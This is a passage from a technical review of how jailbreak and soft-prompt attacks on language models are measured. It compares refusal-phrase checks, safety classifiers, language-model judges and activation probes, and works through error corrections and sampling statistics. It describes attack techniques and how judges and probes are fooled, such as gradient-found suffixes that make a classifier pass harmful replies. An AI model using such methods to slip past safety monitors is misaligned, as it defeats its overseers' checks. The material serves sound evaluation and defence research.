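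The choice of judge also changes the conclusion. By refusal phrases, the best suffix at 0.91 comes close to removing the refusal direction outright at 0.98, and Cakar and colleagues describe it as approaching that ceiling. By the HarmBench classifier the same two methods score 0.01 and 0.62. The last row also shows that the classifier's low scores elsewhere are not simply a failure to flag anything, since it flagged most replies when the researchers removed the refusal direction. (The paper names the other classifier as Llama Guard 2 in the text and Llama Guard 4 in the table, so it is unclear which version produced the middle column.)

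Cakar and colleagues used only refusal phrases in a further experiment on Google's Gemma 3 models. They reported a 100% success rate for the smallest model, which has 270 million parameters, but marked it with an asterisk because the model had become incoherent.

Checking for refusal phrases can also make an attack look weaker than it is. Li and colleagues compared this method with two language-model judges on 3,347 replies to appended soft prompts. Both judges rated 32.7% of the replies safe even though they contained no refusal phrase, and another 14.6% harmful even though they contained one. These errors partly cancel out, so the overall rate can look plausible even when nearly half of the individual labels are wrong.

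The difference between counting by refusal phrases and counting by judges varies across models. On AdvBench, the soft prompt's success rate against Llama-3.2-3B was 82.7% by refusal phrases and 18.1% by the two judges. For Llama 2, the figures were 40.6% and 49.2%. Llama 2 therefore appears much more robust than Llama-3.2-3B by refusal phrases, but much less robust by the judges.

Li and colleagues read some of the replies on which the methods disagreed. One model had answered a request about weapons with a list of baking ingredients. Others had repeated a single token hundreds of times, refused in Chinese, or written a screenplay when asked for a computer program. Harmful replies that were counted as harmless often gave the harmful content and then added a warning.

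### Classifiers and graded scores

A safety classifier is a model trained on replies that people have labelled. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested the HarmBench classifier and three small language models on 596 replies, each with labels from three people. Gao reports precision, the share of flagged replies that really are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful replies that the judge flags. From these one can work out what success rate each judge would have reported:

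| Judge | Precision | Recall | Share of replies rated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The classifier flagged too many harmless replies as harmful, while the language models missed too many harmful ones. Gao also put one refusal sentence in front of replies that the language models had correctly rated harmful. The models then changed their ratings for 39% to 88% of these replies, although the harmful text was still there. The classifier changed its rating for only 0.4%.

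The classifier was much less robust to an attack that used its own weights. Gao ran a gradient-guided search for a suffix to add to each reply, which made the classifier pass 21 of 30 replies that it had confidently and correctly flagged. An optimizer can therefore find a judge's mistakes, which is another reason not to use the final judge to train the attack or choose the soft prompt.

Some judges give a score instead of a yes or no. StrongREJECT, a widely used scoring method, asks whether the reply refuses ($r = 1$ if it does, 0 if not) and rates how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

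$$z = (1 - r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8}$$

A pancake recipe that lists the ingredients but not the amounts might get 3 for specificity and 4 for convincingness, so $z = 5/8 = 0.625$. Nguyen and colleagues would count this as a success because it is above 0.5. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) used a classifier trained to produce StrongREJECT scores. They counted 0.65 or more as a success, 0.35 or less as a failure and anything between as borderline, so a score of 0.625 would be borderline.

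Graded scores are good at excluding empty replies, because StrongREJECT treats a reply with no specific, relevant information as a refusal. They are worse at excluding replies that are detailed but wrong, because StrongREJECT's judge rates how convincing a reply is, not whether it is true, and is instructed to pick the higher score when in doubt.

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight text attacks on three models and scored the replies by checking for refusal phrases, with a classifier, and with a language model following the StrongREJECT instructions. An attack that translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic had a success rate of 96.0% by refusal phrases, 62.7% by the classifier and 2.7% by StrongREJECT. Nguyen and colleagues reviewed 50 of the replies from Vicuna and found that in 31 of them the model had only translated the request back into English. An attack that wrapped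 the request in layers of science fiction had a success rate of 0% by the classifier and 37.3% by StrongREJECT. Neither the classifier nor StrongREJECT is consistently stricter, so no fixed factor can convert one's success rates into the other's.

### Language models as judges

Larger language models may do better than the small ones that Gao tested without tuning their instructions. *ATTCK-R* (2026), a paper on jailbreaks that unfold over long conversations, compares three judges' verdicts with labels that two doctoral students in cybersecurity gave to 300 conversations. The F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 86% for GPT-OSS-20B, 66% for GPT-4o-mini and 62% for Qwen3-8B. GPT-OSS-20B still wrongly flagged about 12% of the harmless conversations and missed about 15% of the harmful ones.

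To reduce false alarms, Li and colleagues used two judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and counted a reply as harmful only if both labeled it harmful. Both judges received the same instructions, which defined a reply as harmful if it gave actionable harmful information, even partially, and as safe if it refused, stayed general, or was off topic or nonsensical.

If two judges each had the error rates of the best judge in *ATTCK-R* and their errors were independent, counting only the replies that both flagged as harmful would cut false alarms from 12% to 1.4% but raise misses from 15% to 28%. That trade is reasonable for researchers who want to avoid overstating an attack, but poor for a developer who wants to show that a model is safe, because missed harmful replies make the model look safer. Li and colleagues also report that counting a reply as harmful when either judge flagged it did not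 change which attack came out ahead.

The two judges agreed on 88.0% of replies. Agreement ranged from 78.3% to 97.9% across combinations of attack, model and benchmark. It was lowest for the appended soft prompt against Llama-3.2-3B, where the judges often disagreed about partial compliance. High agreement does not necessarily mean the judges are right. Two judges that each flagged a random 10% of replies would agree 82% of the time, because both would usually answer "safe".

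When a judge returned no usable answer for a reply, Li and colleagues counted the reply as safe and kept it in the denominator. For the soft prompt against Vicuna on AdvBench, both judges gave valid answers for 514 of 520 replies and rated 240 as harmful, so the reported success rate is 46.2%. Dropping the other six replies would raise it to 46.7%, and counting them as harmful would raise it to 47.3%.

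The difference is small here, but failed calls may not be random. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by Schwinn and others, mentions that submitting harmful queries for judgment often led to account suspensions. If a judge's provider blocks the worst material, the most harmful replies may be the most likely to go unscored. Counting them as safe is cautious when claiming that an attack works, but not when claiming that a model is safe. An evaluator can report both limits by counting all the failed calls first as safe and then as harmful.

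### Human labels and corrections

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports the most pessimistic results on automated judges. The researchers attacked four open models, the largest being Qwen3-32B, and collected the outputs that a StrongREJECT classifier scored above 0.5. People then rated 6,642 of these outputs from 1 to 5, and only 1,437 (22%) scored 3 or more, the threshold for counting as harmful. (The paper prints this share as 78%, which is the share of harmless outputs.) The raters looked at whether the model was trying to comply, so an output could count as harmful even if its instructions would not work.

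The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. Combining them didn't help much, since on some requests they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer. This is a reason to doubt that the errors of any two judges are independent.

Judges can do better than chance on a less selective sample. Every output in this one had already triggered one classifier, which excluded the plain refusals that any judge would get right. Gao's replies came from a more ordinary mix, and the HarmBench classifier labelled 90% of them correctly. But the hard cases matter most when the true success rate is low, because a few false alarms can then make up most of the reported successes.

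If an evaluator knows a judge's error rates, it is possible to correct for them. Chouldechova and colleagues show that, for one reply per request, the expected success rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the true rate, TPR is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags and FPR is the share of harmless replies that it flags. With the best judge in *ATTCK-R*, TPR is 0.85 and FPR is 0.12. A model that never gave a harmful reply would still get an ASR of 12%. If the measured ASR is 30%, solving for $\alpha$ gives $(0.30 - 0.12)/(0.85 - 0.12)$, or about 25%. *ATTCK-R* puts the error in its success rates at about 2.5 points either way, but by this formula that holds only if the true rate is between roughly 35% and 54%.

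Gao and *A Coin Flip for Safety* both use a simpler correction, which multiplies the ASR by the judge's precision. This corrects for false alarms but not for harmful replies the judge missed. It also works only if the precision was measured on the same kind of data, because precision depends on how common harmful replies are. The HarmBench classifier had a precision of 0.835 on Gao's replies, of which 45% were harmful. With the same TPR and FPR on a set where 2% were harmful, its precision would be about 0.11.

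TPR and FPR can also change. In Gao's sample, the HarmBench classifier flagged 16% of the harmless replies, but it flagged none of Llama 2's replies to unattacked requests in the experiment by Cakar and colleagues. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems with a true ASR of 50% each and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The measured ASR is 60% for one system and 46% for the other because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on their replies. They recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each model and each attack.

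In a soft-prompt test, people should therefore label a random sample of the replies from each model under attack, including some that the judge passed as safe. Human labels have errors too. When two annotators independently labelled 80 replies for Gao, they agreed on 75. In two of the five disagreements, an added refusal sentence had misled one of them, as it had misled the language models.

### First attempt, last step or any attempt

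An evaluator can count a single reply to each request. For a universal attack, that reply usually comes from the soft prompt at the last training step. The evaluator can also use any-of-$k$ counting, where a request counts as broken if at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. The attempts may be repeated samples from one soft prompt, or replies generated at different points in training, as in the "any check" figures of Schwinn and colleagues.

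If each attempt has the same chance $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With $p = 0.10$, this gives 41% for five attempts and $1 - 0.9^{20} = 88\%$ for 20.

The formula applies to a single request, and it can be misleading when $p$ is an average over many requests. Suppose the success rate on the first attempt is 10%. If every request has a 10% chance, 20 attempts per request will succeed on about 88% of them. If the attack always works on one request in ten and never on the others, 20 attempts will still succeed on only 10%. An evaluator who knows only the first-attempt rate cannot tell which case applies.

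Chouldechova and colleagues found this pattern in real data. They sampled 49 replies per request from Llama 2 at each of 49 settings, including different sampling temperatures, which control how random token choice is. The average success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, more requests had a small chance of success instead of practically none, and many of these succeeded at least once in 49 attempts.

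A published comparison gave one attack an attack success rate (ASR) of 89% and another 31%. The 89% came from picking the highest-scoring of 392 replies to each request, and the 31% from a single reply after the last of 500 optimization steps. With 392 attempts, even a request with a 1% chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once 98% of the time.

Repeated sampling can expose harmful replies without any attack. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of requests when the researchers took only its most likely output. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each unchanged request, 74.0% of requests produced at least one harmful reply. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 replies from Llama 2 for each of 50 unchanged requests, none of which had succeeded in a single attempt. The share of requests that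 succeeded at least once was 50% when judged by the StrongREJECT instructions, 100% when judged by refusal phrases, and about 42% in an informal reading by one of the researchers.

The right control for an attack with 20 attempts is 20 attempts without the attack, at the same temperature. The two success rates can be close. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 replies from Llama 2 at a high temperature, 83% of the requests succeeded without an attack. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study reached 88% on the same model with about as many attempts, although with a different judge.

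Any-of-k counting also magnifies the effect of the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, it will report a success on 18% of requests after 20 attempts and on 39.5% after 50, even if every reply is harmless. Replies from neighbouring training steps resemble each other, so the errors will probably accumulate more slowly. In one test in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that samples replies to many randomly altered copies of a request dropped from first place to last after the correction for precision. The researchers suggest collecting several flagged replies to each request instead of stopping at the first.

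There are still good reasons to use any-of-k counting. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) defends it as a measure of what a model can produce, and reports that much of the increase in measured success comes from the first few extra samples. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, found that adding repeated sampling to existing attacks raised their success rates by up to 37%, and argue that tests with a single output overestimate robustness. Someone who has downloaded a model can try as often as they like, so the any-of-k rate is the relevant one for them if they can recognise a useful reply. The first-attempt rate is better for comparing two soft prompts or two models, because extra attempts push both success rates towards 100% and hide the difference. A plot of success rate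 against the number of attempts shows both the first-attempt rate and the any-of-k rate.

### Sampling error

Even with a perfect judge, the ASR depends on which requests happened to be in the test. Suppose an attack fails on all 40 test requests. If its true success rate were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{40}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/40} \approx 0.072$$

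A true success rate of up to about 7.2% is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence. To bring this bound below 1%, the evaluator would need 299 requests with no successes.

When some attacks succeed, evaluators commonly use the bootstrap. They draw a new set of results at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, compute its ASR, and do this thousands of times to see how much the ASR varies. For the appended soft prompt's ASR of 18.1% against Llama-3.2-3B on 520 requests, Li and colleagues obtained a 95% interval of 14.8% to 21.5%. The bootstrap does not work when there are no successes, because every new set will also contain none and the interval will run from zero to zero.

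More attempts at each request do not make up for testing too few requests. Twenty attempts at each of 40 requests produce 800 replies, but they are weak evidence of how the model would respond to a forty-first request. Near-duplicate requests cause the same problem, and Nguyen and colleagues used a 50-request subset of AdvBench that earlier researchers had chosen to avoid them. With only 50 requests, each one accounts for two percentage points of the attack success rate (ASR). These confidence intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of requests, so an ASR of 60% with a narrow interval can still be far off if the judge mislabels replies.

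### Small changes to the prompt

The text around the request can change the result by more than the sampling error. In *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025) ran the 520 AdvBench requests on seven open models with and without certain pieces of surrounding text. In one test they encoded the requests in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits, and removed a short system prompt that told the model to be cautious and harmless. The ASR rose from 22% to 31% for Llama 2 and from 1.5% to 6.5% for Llama 3, but fell from 96% to 93% for one version of Zephyr. All three changes were statistically significant.

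Machado and colleagues saw a much larger effect when they removed an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure" if the model knew the answer. The ASR for the same Zephyr model fell from 96% to zero. Their tables give figures between 22% and 24% for what appears to be the same set-up on Llama 2, so a difference of a point or two may be noise, but these changes are far larger.

Machado and colleagues looked at 40 papers on the safety of language models and found that only about 5% used statistical tests to examine how the attack success rate varied. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) argue in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* that researchers should publish how much the rate varies across an attack's settings, alongside the rate itself.

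For a soft prompt, those settings include the number of vectors, their position and the step size. The vectors may also have adapted to the system prompt used in training, so it is worth testing the finished soft prompt under a second system prompt, without further training, and reporting both rates.

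## Measuring harm from internal activations

A judge reads only the finished text. An evaluator with white-box access can also record the model's activations while it processes the request and generates the reply, and check them for signs of harm. A run consists of one request, any soft prompt added to it, and the reply. The activation-based harm rate is the share of attacked runs whose activations score above a fixed threshold on a calibrated harm detector.

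The literature has no standard version of this rate. Published detectors use different layers, token positions and limits on false alarms, and many filter harmful requests rather than measure how often an attack succeeds. An evaluator can still assemble a rate from common parts: labelled runs, a direction or probe that turns activations into scores, a rule for combining scores across tokens, and a threshold set using benign runs.

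### Harmful requests, refusals and harmful replies

Activations can carry at least three signals that are easy to confuse: that the request is harmful, that the model is about to refuse, and that the reply it is generating is harmful.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last of the few fixed template tokens that the software adds afterwards to mark the start of the model's turn. At the last instruction token, activations grouped by whether the instruction was harmful. At the last template token, they grouped by whether the model would refuse, so the activations for a harmful instruction that the model accepted resembled those for a harmless one.

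*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* tested models by asking them whether a harmless instruction could cause harm. Adding the harm direction to the activations changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". In an online discussion of the paper, the researchers say that the refusal direction may mostly promote the wording of a refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) also finds the separation in GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model. It reports a cosine of 0.16 between the two directions, where 1 would mean they were identical and 0 that they were perpendicular.

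The refusal direction is a poor harm detector for this purpose. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* found that adversarial text suffixes suppress this direction, so a detector built on it could give its lowest scores when the attack works.

A signal about the request has a different weakness, in that it does not show whether the model will answer. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, studied an attack that begins the model's reply with an affirmative phrase. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the attack cut the refusal rate for harmful requests from 100% to 3%. A probe at the last prompt token scored the requests that the model now answered at 0.975 and those it refused without the attack at 0.966. Benign requests scored 0.055. The attack could not have changed these scores, because the model computes the activations at that token before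 the reply begins.

If a soft prompt is placed after the request, a harm rate measured at the request's last word would also be the same whether the attack always succeeded or always failed. Other placements can change that rate, but it would still reflect the request rather than whether the attack succeeded.

To measure harmful output, the detector has to use activations from the reply. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, computed separate harm and refusal directions from the first 32 tokens of replies. They then compared three kinds of successful text jailbreak on Llama-3.1-8B:

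| Jailbreak | Harm signal in prompt | Refusal signal in prompt | Both signals in reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona for the model to play | High | Low | High |
| Reworded request | Below zero | High | High |
| Request hidden in code | Low | Low | Moderate |

All three kinds of jailbreak produced some harm signal in the reply, including the two that had suppressed it in the prompt. The reworded requests also succeeded despite a high refusal signal, so that signal doesn't reliably predict what the model will do. Chua and colleagues took each reply score at the token position where that kind of jailbreak scored highest, which biases the test towards finding a signal. They also left out gradient-based attacks, so the result may not hold for soft prompts.

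### Labelled runs

An evaluator needs examples of harmful replies to build a detector for them, but a safety-trained model seldom produces any. Chua and colleagues obtained examples by removing the refusal direction from the model's activations so that it complied with harmful requests. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) instead used a prepared set of harmful responses and collected the model's activations at each token.

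The harmful and benign runs should be as similar as possible apart from harm. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the harmful and harmless instructions also differed in how they ended. The researchers computed a harm direction at the last token of each instruction, but 84% of the harmful instructions ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. The final token explained the scores along this direction in 71 of 75 pretraining runs, so the researchers did not use the direction as a comparison for refusal.

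Length is another possible confound. *SKIN-DEEP* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) controlled for it by matching 500 harmful requests with 500 benign instructions by token count. Phrasing is harder to control. Kwon trained a probe on AdvBench, whose requests are mostly blunt commands. The probe gave an average score of 0.97 to harmful requests of that kind but only 0.49 to differently worded ones from XSTest, a test set that also includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. Training on several sources made the probe more sensitive, but the share of harmless XSTest requests it flagged rose from 12% to 64%. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes that were over 98% accurate on data like their training data and found that their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other data.

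For the model that refuses to give pancake recipes, the benign runs should include waffle recipes, a history of the pancake, and refusals of pancake requests. Without such examples, the detector may learn to flag the topic of pancakes instead of pancake recipes, and so count successful refusals as harm.

### From activations to scores

The simplest detector is a difference-in-means direction. Let $h_{\ell,t}(r)$ be the activation at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$ in run $r$, and let $H$ and $B$ be the sets of harmful and benign runs. The direction is the difference between the two average activations, scaled to length 1:

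$$v = \frac{\mu_H - \mu_B}{\lVert \mu_H - \mu_B \rVert}, \qquad \mu_H = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{r \in H} h_{\ell,t}(r), \qquad \mu_B = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{r \in B} h_{\ell,t}(r)$$

The score of a new activation is its projection onto this direction, $s_t = v \cdot h_{\ell,t}$. If each activation had only two numbers, the average might be $(2, 1)$ for pancake recipes and $(-1, -3)$ for benign replies. Dividing the difference, $(3, 4)$, by its length, 5, gives $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. A new activation of $(1.5, 0.5)$ would score $0.6 \times 1.5 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 1.3$. The average pancake recipe scores 2 and the average benign reply scores −3, so this activation looks much more like one from a pancake recipe.

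A difference between averages ignores how much the runs vary within each group. Linear discriminant analysis accounts for this variation by using $v \propto S_W^{-1}(\mu_H - \mu_B)$, where the matrix $S_W$ describes the variation within the groups. This gives less weight to activation values that vary widely among runs with the same label. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) found that the method improved their detector's F1 score by only 0.5 to 0.8 points.

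The alternative is a probe, a small classifier trained on the labelled activations. A linear probe computes

$$s_t = \sigma(w \cdot h_{\ell,t} + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

where training chooses the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ so that harmful runs score near 1 and benign runs near 0. In *SKIN-DEEP*, linear probes separated harmful from benign requests with an accuracy of 90% to 96% on four models. Larger probes can draw curved boundaries, but they also have more ways to fit accidental features of the training data.

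### Choosing the layer

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* computed a candidate direction for every layer and template token from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then chose the one that best controlled refusal when removed or added. A harm detector instead needs to be tested on how well each layer separates harmful from benign runs that were not used to fit the direction. Lee and colleagues found that the depth at which harmful and benign requests separate most strongly varies between model families.

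A detector can separate harmful from harmless requests well and still be measuring refusal rather than harm. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chua and colleagues found that the harm and refusal directions were closely aligned at layer 12 and nearly perpendicular at layer 27. A detector at layer 12 may therefore work well on ordinary requests, where harm and refusal occur together, but fail on an attack that suppresses refusal. Comparing the two directions at each candidate layer is a simple way to check for this problem.

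### Combining the scores of many tokens

A reply of 300 tokens has 300 scores, which the evaluator has to reduce to one. Taking the maximum can make a single word decisive. Suppose one reply is a soup recipe that mentions pancake batter once, and another is a pancake recipe:

| Reply | Token scores | Maximum | Mean | Highest three-token average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | 0.2, 0.4, 3.0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
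| Pancakes | 1.4, 1.6, 1.5, 1.7, 1.3, 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The maximum ranks the soup recipe as more harmful. The mean gets the order right here, but it would dilute a short harmful passage in a long reply. Averaging over a sliding window of $M$ tokens and taking the highest average is a compromise:

$$S(r) = \max_t \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} s_{t-k}$$

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) trains a probe on the average of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows, so that a few technical terms cannot determine the result on their own. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this method improved the share of harmful exchanges detected by 35.55% relative to strong earlier probes. One of those earlier probes had an AUROC of 97.40%, which is the chance that a random harmful exchange scores higher than a random benign one. A probe with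 a high AUROC can therefore still miss many harmful exchanges at a strict threshold.

Other results also count against any universal rule. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) took the maximum probe score over all prompt tokens. This flagged every jailbreak prompt on all three models tested, but also every harmless prompt in XSTest. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), however, replacing the maximum of learned features with the mean cut a detector's detection rate for one type of jailbreak from 100% to zero. The evaluator should choose the rule on held-out labelled runs before scoring the attack.

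### The threshold and the rate

The threshold $\tau$ comes from benign runs that the evaluator did not use to build the detector. It is the lowest value at which no more than a chosen share $f$ of them score higher:

$$\frac{1}{|B'|}\sum_{r \in B'} \mathbf{1}[S(r) > \tau] \le f$$

With 1,000 benign runs in $B'$ and $f = 1\%$, at most ten may exceed the threshold. With 100 runs, a single odd reply could decide where it falls. The activation-based harm rate for $n$ attacked runs is then

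$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[S(r_i) > \tau]$$

If 60 of 200 attacked runs score above the threshold, $A$ is 30%.

The choice of benign runs matters as much as the percentage. Hu and colleagues allowed 10% false positives on XSTest, while *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* set its threshold on WildChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. XSTest contains many harmless requests that sound dangerous, so Hu and colleagues' detector would probably flag fewer than 10% of ordinary requests.

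For a soft-prompt test, some of the benign runs used to set the threshold should be harmless requests with the soft prompt attached. The soft prompt's vectors may raise the score of any reply, so a threshold set only on ordinary text could misclassify harmless replies as harmful. The evaluator should use the same threshold for every attack in the comparison.

### When activations and output disagree

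Comparing the detector's result with a judge's verdict on the same run gives four combinations:

| Activation score | Output | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| High | Harmful | The attack prevented a refusal, but the harm signal remained |
| High | Harmless | A false alarm, a refusal that discusses the topic, a harmful reply that broke down, or an error by the judge |
| Low | Harmful | The detector missed the signal, the signal was absent, or the judge was wrong |
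| Low | Harmless | The attack failed, or it led the model to a different subject |

When the reply and the activations both score high for harm, a monitor that uses activations might have stopped the reply even though the safety training failed. When both scores are low, the evaluator has some evidence of robustness but should still read a sample of the replies. For example, if a soft prompt only makes the model write about baking soda, a better attack might still make it answer a pancake request it was trained to refuse.

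When the detector gives a high score but the output is harmless, researchers should read the output closely before counting the case as a near miss. If the reply starts to give a recipe and then repeats one word, the attack got past the refusal but damaged the model's ability to answer. If the reply is a clear refusal, the detector is probably responding to the topic.

Runs that produce harmful output but score low are the main threat to the rate, because the evaluator would count them as safe. A new probe can help explain the low scores. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) studied attacks that leave the text unchanged but split it into different tokens. On the model that had not been trained against the attack, a frozen refusal probe and a newly fitted one both read 0.397 under attack. The researchers conclude that the signal was absent, rather than somewhere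 a fixed probe would miss it. However, they fitted the new probe on activations without the attack, so it might also have missed a signal that had moved. A stronger test is to fit a probe on some of the attacked runs, using human labels, and try it on the rest. If it separates harmful from harmless replies, the signal is still there and the original detector needs replacing.

### Recent detectors

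Mohammad and Bayazıt use the activations of every layer. They compute a harm direction for each layer by linear discriminant analysis and take the cosine between that direction and the activation at the last prompt token:

$$p_\ell = \frac{h_\ell \cdot v_\ell}{\lVert h_\ell \rVert \, \lVert v_\ell \rVert}$$

The sequence $p_1, \dots, p_L$ is the request's harm trajectory. In Llama-3.1-8B, the trajectories of harmful requests stay near zero for about eight layers, then rise steadily to around 0.4 or more. Those of benign requests stay flat or fluctuate around zero. The detector, HERALD, summarises each trajectory in seven numbers: its final value, its average, its total rise, its curvature, the share of steps on which it rises, the layer at which it first passes a set level, and its value at that layer. A classifier with fewer than 300 parameters then labels the request.

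HERALD's average F1 score over eight sets of text prompts ranged from 84.7 on Qwen3-8B to 89.3 on OLMo2-7B. On OLMo2-7B it scored 98.4 on a set of jailbreaks but only 74.6 on ToxicChat. A simpler design can also do well on easy data. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained a probe on the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B and got F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three datasets. For the 99%, they used only the plain requests from a dataset that also contains adversarial ones.

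Hu and colleagues looked for the places where refusal begins. They copied activations from a harmful request into a harmless one that differed by a key word, and checked whether the model then refused. Across 40 such pairs, the strongest effect outside the harmful word itself came from the tokens just after it, in the middle layers, and it was weaker at the end of the prompt. They call this pattern a refusal trajectory. Their detector, SALO, scans a block of layers and token positions for it with small learned filters. They trained it on about 5,500 prompts, excluding jailbreaks, and set the threshold at 10% false positives on XSTest. The table gives the percentage of attacked prompts that SALO and a linear probe flagged at their frozen thresholds:

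| Model | Detector | No attack | Prefilled reply | Text suffix | AutoDAN jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Linear probe | 99.0 | 96.5 | 82.9 | 99.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SALO | 99.0 | 99.4 | 88.3 | 98.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Linear probe | 98.7 | 68.1 | 71.0 | 32.0 |
| Mistral-7B | SALO | 99.0 | 99.4 | 96.5 | 98.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Linear probe | 93.4 | 87.3 | 64.2 | 98.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SALO | 98.3 | 98.8 | 85.4 | 100.0 |

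SALO's results vary much less between attacks than the linear probe's. But these are detection rates for harmful requests, whether or not the model complied. With text suffixes on Llama-3.1-8B, SALO flagged 85.4% of requests, while the attack succeeded on only 11.7%. SALO did well as a filter in this case, but treating 85.4% as a harm rate would overstate the harm about sevenfold. SALO also depends on the model decoding the request, and Hu and colleagues warn that encoded text may not trigger the refusal trajectory.

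*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* contains the closest published test to a soft-prompt harm rate. It used a linear probe on the reply and replaced the whole reply with a refusal if any token scored above the threshold. The probe cut the success rate of an attack that optimised input embeddings directly from 92.1% to 16.3% on Mistral-7B and from 80.4% to 16.8% on Llama-3-8B. A probe with two hidden layers cut it further, to 13.0% and 12.2%. Either probe raised the share of ordinary WildChat requests refused from 2.0% to 3.6% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3.

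### Correcting for missed harm

The measured rate $A$ needs the same correction for false alarms and misses as the ASR from an imperfect output judge. If the detector's catch rate $c$ is the share of harmful runs that it flags, and $f$ is its false-positive rate, the corrected harm rate is

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{A - f}{c - f}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator. In the invented test with 60 flagged runs out of 200, $A$ is 30%. Suppose that $f$ is 1%. If the detector catches 90% of harmful runs, the corrected harm rate is $0.29/0.89$, or 33%. If it catches only 50%, the rate is $0.29/0.49$, or 59%. In whole runs, the two cases look roughly like this:

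| Runs | Catch rate 90% | Catch rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and flagged | 59 | 59 |
| Harmless but flagged | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful but missed | 6 | 59 |
| Harmless and not flagged | 134 | 81 |

The evaluator observes the same 60 flags in both cases. Only the catch rate, which comes from outside the formula, tells them apart.

When a model is given a soft prompt, a detector trained on activations from ordinary text may encounter activations unlike any in its training data. *Are All Models Multimodal?* (2026) compared real token embeddings with soft prompts produced by speech adapters, which convert audio into input vectors. The soft prompts had a median cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.14 with the nearest token, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 for real tokens. *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) found that trained soft prompts also affect a model's activations differently from written instructions,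 with effects concentrated in the later layers.

Even text attacks can lower a probe's catch rate considerably. Doda tested probes on the same harmful requests with and without jailbreak templates. With the templates, the catch rate fell from 95.0% to 72.2% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 95.0% to 63.6% on OLMo3-7B. If an evaluator estimated the number of harmful requests in the jailbroken OLMo3 set by dividing the number flagged by the original 95%, the estimate would be about a third too low, ignoring false alarms.

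The catch rate can also rise. In the circuit-breaker study, a reply still counted as harmful only if the probe failed to flag it, so the fall in each attack's success rate gives the linear probe's catch rate on successful attacks:

| Attack | Mistral-7B: success before → after | Caught | Llama-3-8B: success before → after | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% → 16.6% | 71% | 12.4% → 6.6% | 47% |
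| Manual jailbreaks | 77.4% → 7.4% | 90% | 8.3% → 1.7% | 80% |
| Jailbreaks written by a language model | 85.8% → 27.5% | 68% | 17.4% → 8.3% | 52% |
| Text suffixes | 88.7% → 18.0% | 80% | 44.5% → 11.6% | 74% |
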